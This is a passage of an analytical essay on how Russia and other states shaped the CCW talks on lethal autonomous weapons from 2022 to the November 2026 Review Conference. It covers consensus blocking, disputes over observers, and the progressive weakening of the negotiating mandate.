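Much of what remained was also compatible with Russia's paper, WP.9, which accepted that the choice of weapons is not unlimited, that existing law applies in full and that a human is responsible for using the weapon. On Monday Russia had denied that it was evading state responsibility. The final report therefore contained little that Russia had opposed during the week.

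### How far Russia was responsible

Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* concludes that Russia "effectively vetoed any progress". Stop Killer Robots agrees, adding that virtually all states engaged constructively with the draft during the first four days. The campaign also claims that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations, which is an overstatement. Boulanin groups the British and US-led papers with Russia's because all three start from the premise that existing law is sufficient. However, the United States accepted that its proposal was compatible with the two-tier approach, and on Monday it identified that approach as the area where progress was possible.

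Boulanin writes that Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India criticized most of the text, and that the three spent much of their speaking time on formalities. This left less time for the proposals and, in Boulanin's view, eventually undermined the adoption of conclusions. The United Nations' *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022), a speaking log for Tuesday morning, records that in a meeting of nearly three hours, Cuba spoke for 27 minutes, the United States for 19, Russia for 15 and India for less than three. Campaign groups and a university together spoke for about 26 minutes.

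The log suggests that Russia was not monopolising the discussion at that stage, though it covers only one of ten meetings and does not separate procedure from substance. Cuba spoke longest, but in criticising other papers that week it argued for stricter rules and clearer state responsibility, the opposite of Russia's position. India, by contrast, joined Russia against the campaigners and, according to Acheson, resisted any real change to the mandate, as did a few other states. India might still have blocked a stronger mandate even if Russia had given way.

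Some of the delay had nothing to do with Russia. The seven European states wanted the report to affirm that the convention "remains the appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons, and Damico put this into paragraph 15 of his draft. The Group's 2019 guiding principles call it only "an appropriate forum". Changing "an" to "the" would make it harder for states to take the subject elsewhere. Moyes asked on Tuesday whether the seven meant to reopen an agreed text or had simply drafted loosely.

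Article 36 complained that the proposal wasted half a day and failed to win even American support. It especially criticized Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, which had promised action on these weapons. The criticism is fair, although the campaigners who contested the wording also spent time on it. Half a day is one meeting in ten, and the Group still got through the draft's conclusions by Wednesday. Another half-day would hardly have changed Russia's mind about rules it rejected in principle.

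Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a treaty, so the Group could not have agreed to negotiate one even without Russia. But the draft did not require a treaty, so their opposition does not explain the deletions either. Russia's objection was therefore probably the decisive reason the text on human control was removed.

Stop Killer Robots writes that Friday's private talks involved "certain states, including Russia", so other delegations may also have asked for deletions that they did not defend in public. The remaining delegations then accepted the result. In 2021 the Belgian chair had attached his own summary of the substance to the report, but the 2022 report has only two annexes, the programme of work and the list of documents.

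The campaigners drew conclusions about the forum as well as about Russia. Stop Killer Robots called the convention a "failed forum" and said that states that insisted on staying there were complicit in the deadlock. Article 36 asked whether it was justified to spend over 300,000 dollars on meetings where states agreed only that the meetings had taken place, and doubted that Brazil would want to chair the Group again. Article 36 also saw some progress in the growing agreement on what human control requires. Human Rights Watch (2022), a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, attributed the lack of progress to the consensus rule and the absence of a common purpose among the parties.

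Since 2021 the Red Cross had recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and Human Rights Watch lists the organization among those who regard a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. The July report contains no such ban and mentions a treaty only as one of the five options.

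## November 2022 to November 2026: observers, working days and the choice of forum

The July report left open how many days the Group would meet in 2023. The parties had to decide this at their annual meeting in Geneva on 16–18 November 2022, chaired by Ambassador Czech of Poland. The meeting covered all of the convention's business, and autonomous weapons took up only a small part of the three days.

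The fullest account is Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots after civil society* (2022). In the formal sittings, a handful of states proposed amendments to the Group's report that the campaign considered largely irrelevant. States wanted between ten and twenty days of meetings in 2023. Those that wanted twenty argued that the Group needed the time to reach agreement, while Russia made clear early on that it wanted ten. At 18:00 on Friday delegates had still not decided, and they moved to another room without interpreters or a live stream. The campaign's page dates that evening to 18 December, but the meeting ended on 18 November.

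Russia then demanded, as it had in July, that campaigners leave, and several states again defended them. Damico had refused in July, but Czech asked the campaigners to go. The consensus rule did not oblige the chair to make them leave. Czech may have feared that a long argument about who could attend would leave no time to settle the calendar.

Several hours later the remaining delegates agreed on ten days, 6–10 March and 15–19 May. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022) presents this as Russia overriding a majority that preferred twenty. Stop Killer Robots refers to "those seeking 10", so other states probably wanted ten days too, although neither account names them. The consensus rule favoured the lower number in any case, because without agreement the Group would not have met at all, and states that wanted a treaty had more to lose from that than Russia did.

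Acheson also describes delegates arguing for hours over whether to include the document number of a past report. Russia objected when others said it was "blocking" things, on the ground that the word does not appear in the rules of procedure. It took a similar approach to incendiary weapons, again rejecting any discussion of them after refusing to allow even one day on the subject in 2021. Israel had also repeatedly opposed such discussions.

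### Whether to leave the convention

Human Rights Watch had already called for "a different avenue" in December 2021, naming India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main obstacles. Boulanin writes that after the 2022 talks, many states and observers saw Russia's opposition as a politically motivated refusal to let the convention achieve anything of substance on autonomous weapons. Chile, Mexico and the campaigners regarded the convention as a dead end because there was little point in waiting for consensus if that refusal continued.

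Acheson pointed to other routes that had worked. Groups of willing states negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the UN's consensus forums, and the General Assembly produced the treaties on nuclear weapons and the arms trade. The arms trade treaty is perhaps the closest precedent. States negotiated it under a consensus rule, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. The General Assembly adopted the same text by a vote a few days later.

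France, India, Russia and the United States answered that talks on rules for autonomous weapons must include the major military powers. The bans on mines and cluster munitions partly support this argument, since China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither. But the argument is more convincing from France than from Russia. France had proposed outlawing systems that operate completely outside human control, so it wanted the major powers present to agree to binding limits. Russia wanted them present in a forum where it could block any new binding rules.

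The two sides were also weighing different effects. A treaty without Russia might still change what other armies buy and what manufacturers are willing to sell, but it would not legally limit Russian weapons. A consensus text could do so only to the extent that Russia agreed.

Supporters of new rules began to gather backing at the UN General Assembly in New York. In October 2022, Austria read out a joint statement there in which 70 states called for internationally agreed rules and limits. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, asking the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, setting up informal consultations in New York.

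Russia voted against both. It argued, essentially as it had in 2021, that the Group was the right place for the subject and that a second track would undermine it. In late 2025 Russia voted against a third resolution, 80/57, and this time the United States did too.

The talks stayed in Geneva after these votes. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and in resolution 80/57 the UN General Assembly called on the parties to the convention to complete the Group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The majority was using the Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks while keeping open the possibility of moving them elsewhere.

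### What consensus produced after 2022

The Group met in 2023 for the ten days that Russia had wanted, and in May it adopted a much more substantive report than the previous one. The report rules out the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and it treats control over the weapons as necessary for compliance. It calls on states to train operators and, when necessary, to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

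Much of this resembles what was cut from Damico's draft in July 2022. Yet the decision rule and the number of days had not changed, and Russia still opposed a treaty. So neither the consensus rule nor a ten-day limit always leads to an empty text.

The new wording was easier for Russia to accept. The 2023 report mentions "control" without the word "human", and the phrase "when necessary" lets each state judge when the limits apply. Russia had also acknowledged in its 2021 paper that such limits could make weapons more predictable. This suggests that a consensus report can include what the most reluctant state already concedes, provided that state is willing to let the others write it down, which Russia was not in July 2022.

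In November 2023 the parties gave the Group a mandate until the end of 2026 to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The next words, "without prejudging its nature", left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the Group from 2024, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". States that wanted a protocol could treat the elements as its first draft, while Russia, which welcomed the mandate, had not committed itself to any particular legal form.

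The Dutch chair collected the elements in a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains formulations on which the Group had "provisionally found consensus". It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without further intervention. Russia had resisted defining these weapons by function in 2018 but had apparently let this definition through for the time being. It could still withdraw its consent, because the Group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

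Meanwhile, support for turning the elements into a treaty grew. In September 2025 Brazil told the Group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations within the convention. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.

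### Observers as a condition for starting

The Group made some progress on substance, but the annual meetings of parties became harder to open. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers' participation. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, calls this taking the conference hostage. Russia took the floor six times and fifteen other states spoke before the chair moved the meeting into informal mode, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024).

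This combined Russia's 2022 disputes over the agenda (March) and campaigners (July). Because Russia made limits on observers a condition for adopting the rules of procedure, it no longer needed other delegations to support it against the chair.

The Group kept its mandate at the 2024 meeting, which Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) describes as ending "without notable progress". The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will, its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates of two Group sessions and a Review Conference in 2026. Without a debate, observers had little opportunity to speak.

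The dispute resumed in the week before that conference. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual meetings on the convention's existing protocols, which deal with mines, booby-traps and explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) sets out Russia's terms. Observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

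Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, thinks Russia's real target is the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia's representative accused the EU of abusing its status "to politicise the discussion".

Russia's objection had some merit, because all 27 EU members are parties and can speak for themselves, so the EU's statements give them an additional voice. But the proposed restrictions would not have served their stated purpose, since any EU member could have read out the condemnation in its own name. They would have most affected observers with no state to speak for them, such as the Red Cross and the campaign groups.

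Ireland said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that the conditions would let one delegation take over the president's powers. The United Kingdom said that putting observers at the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States and Panama also disagreed with Russia.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda again when the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. The conference had five days, like the Group's session in March 2022. This time delegations had a proposal to negotiate a treaty, and by Tuesday they were debating it.

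### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Group held its last session under the old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a report containing its elements. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey called the elements "a solid basis" for work under the next mandate shortly before the adoption. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the report as heavily watered down.

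Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the Review Conference launch negotiations. In October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not support the statement, and the United States largely preferred to let states impose their own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes an Irish-led plan for 25 days of talks in 2027, compared with the 10 that Russia had accepted for 2023.

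The proposal before the conference was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and Løvold reports that a clear majority supported it early in the week. The parties then weakened it in stages:

- By Thursday evening they had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that is still in dispute. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate.
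- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant, since the convention is itself a framework with protocols.
- During the night the protocol became "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
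- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

These talks took place behind closed doors, so Løvold's account of who objected to what is partly second-hand. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected a tactic, since a negotiator who cannot make concessions leaves the others to make them. That explanation is plausible, but the constraint may also have been real, because Russia had been asking since at least 2021 for a mandate to discuss rather than negotiate.

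Løvold mentions only Russia's objection to the 2:00 text. The United States may have been ready to accept it, or may have been content to let Russia object. Either way, the other delegations had by then given up the promise of a binding protocol to win both countries' agreement. Russia's final objections removed the word "negotiate" and any indication of what the instrument would contain.

The loss of the word "negotiate" may have mattered less than the struggle over it suggests. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The more important difference is that the committee had to write a convention, while the Group has to write an instrument whose legal force the parties have yet to settle. The committee could also vote if consensus failed, which the Group cannot do.

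The Group's mandates since 2021 nevertheless show some movement, from "possible measures" to the elements of an instrument and now to an instrument itself.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The conference missed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of starting negotiations on a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

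Other large arms producers also resisted binding rules. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Reuters, wrote that about 100 states had wanted regulation as soon as possible and that major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had opposed it. But as in 2022, the accounts of the last night identify Russia as the state that refused the final compromise.

The argument over where to negotiate has started again. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the mine ban. Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. States that stay in the current talks have until 2028 to write the instrument, and every party, including Russia, would have to agree to make it a binding protocol.
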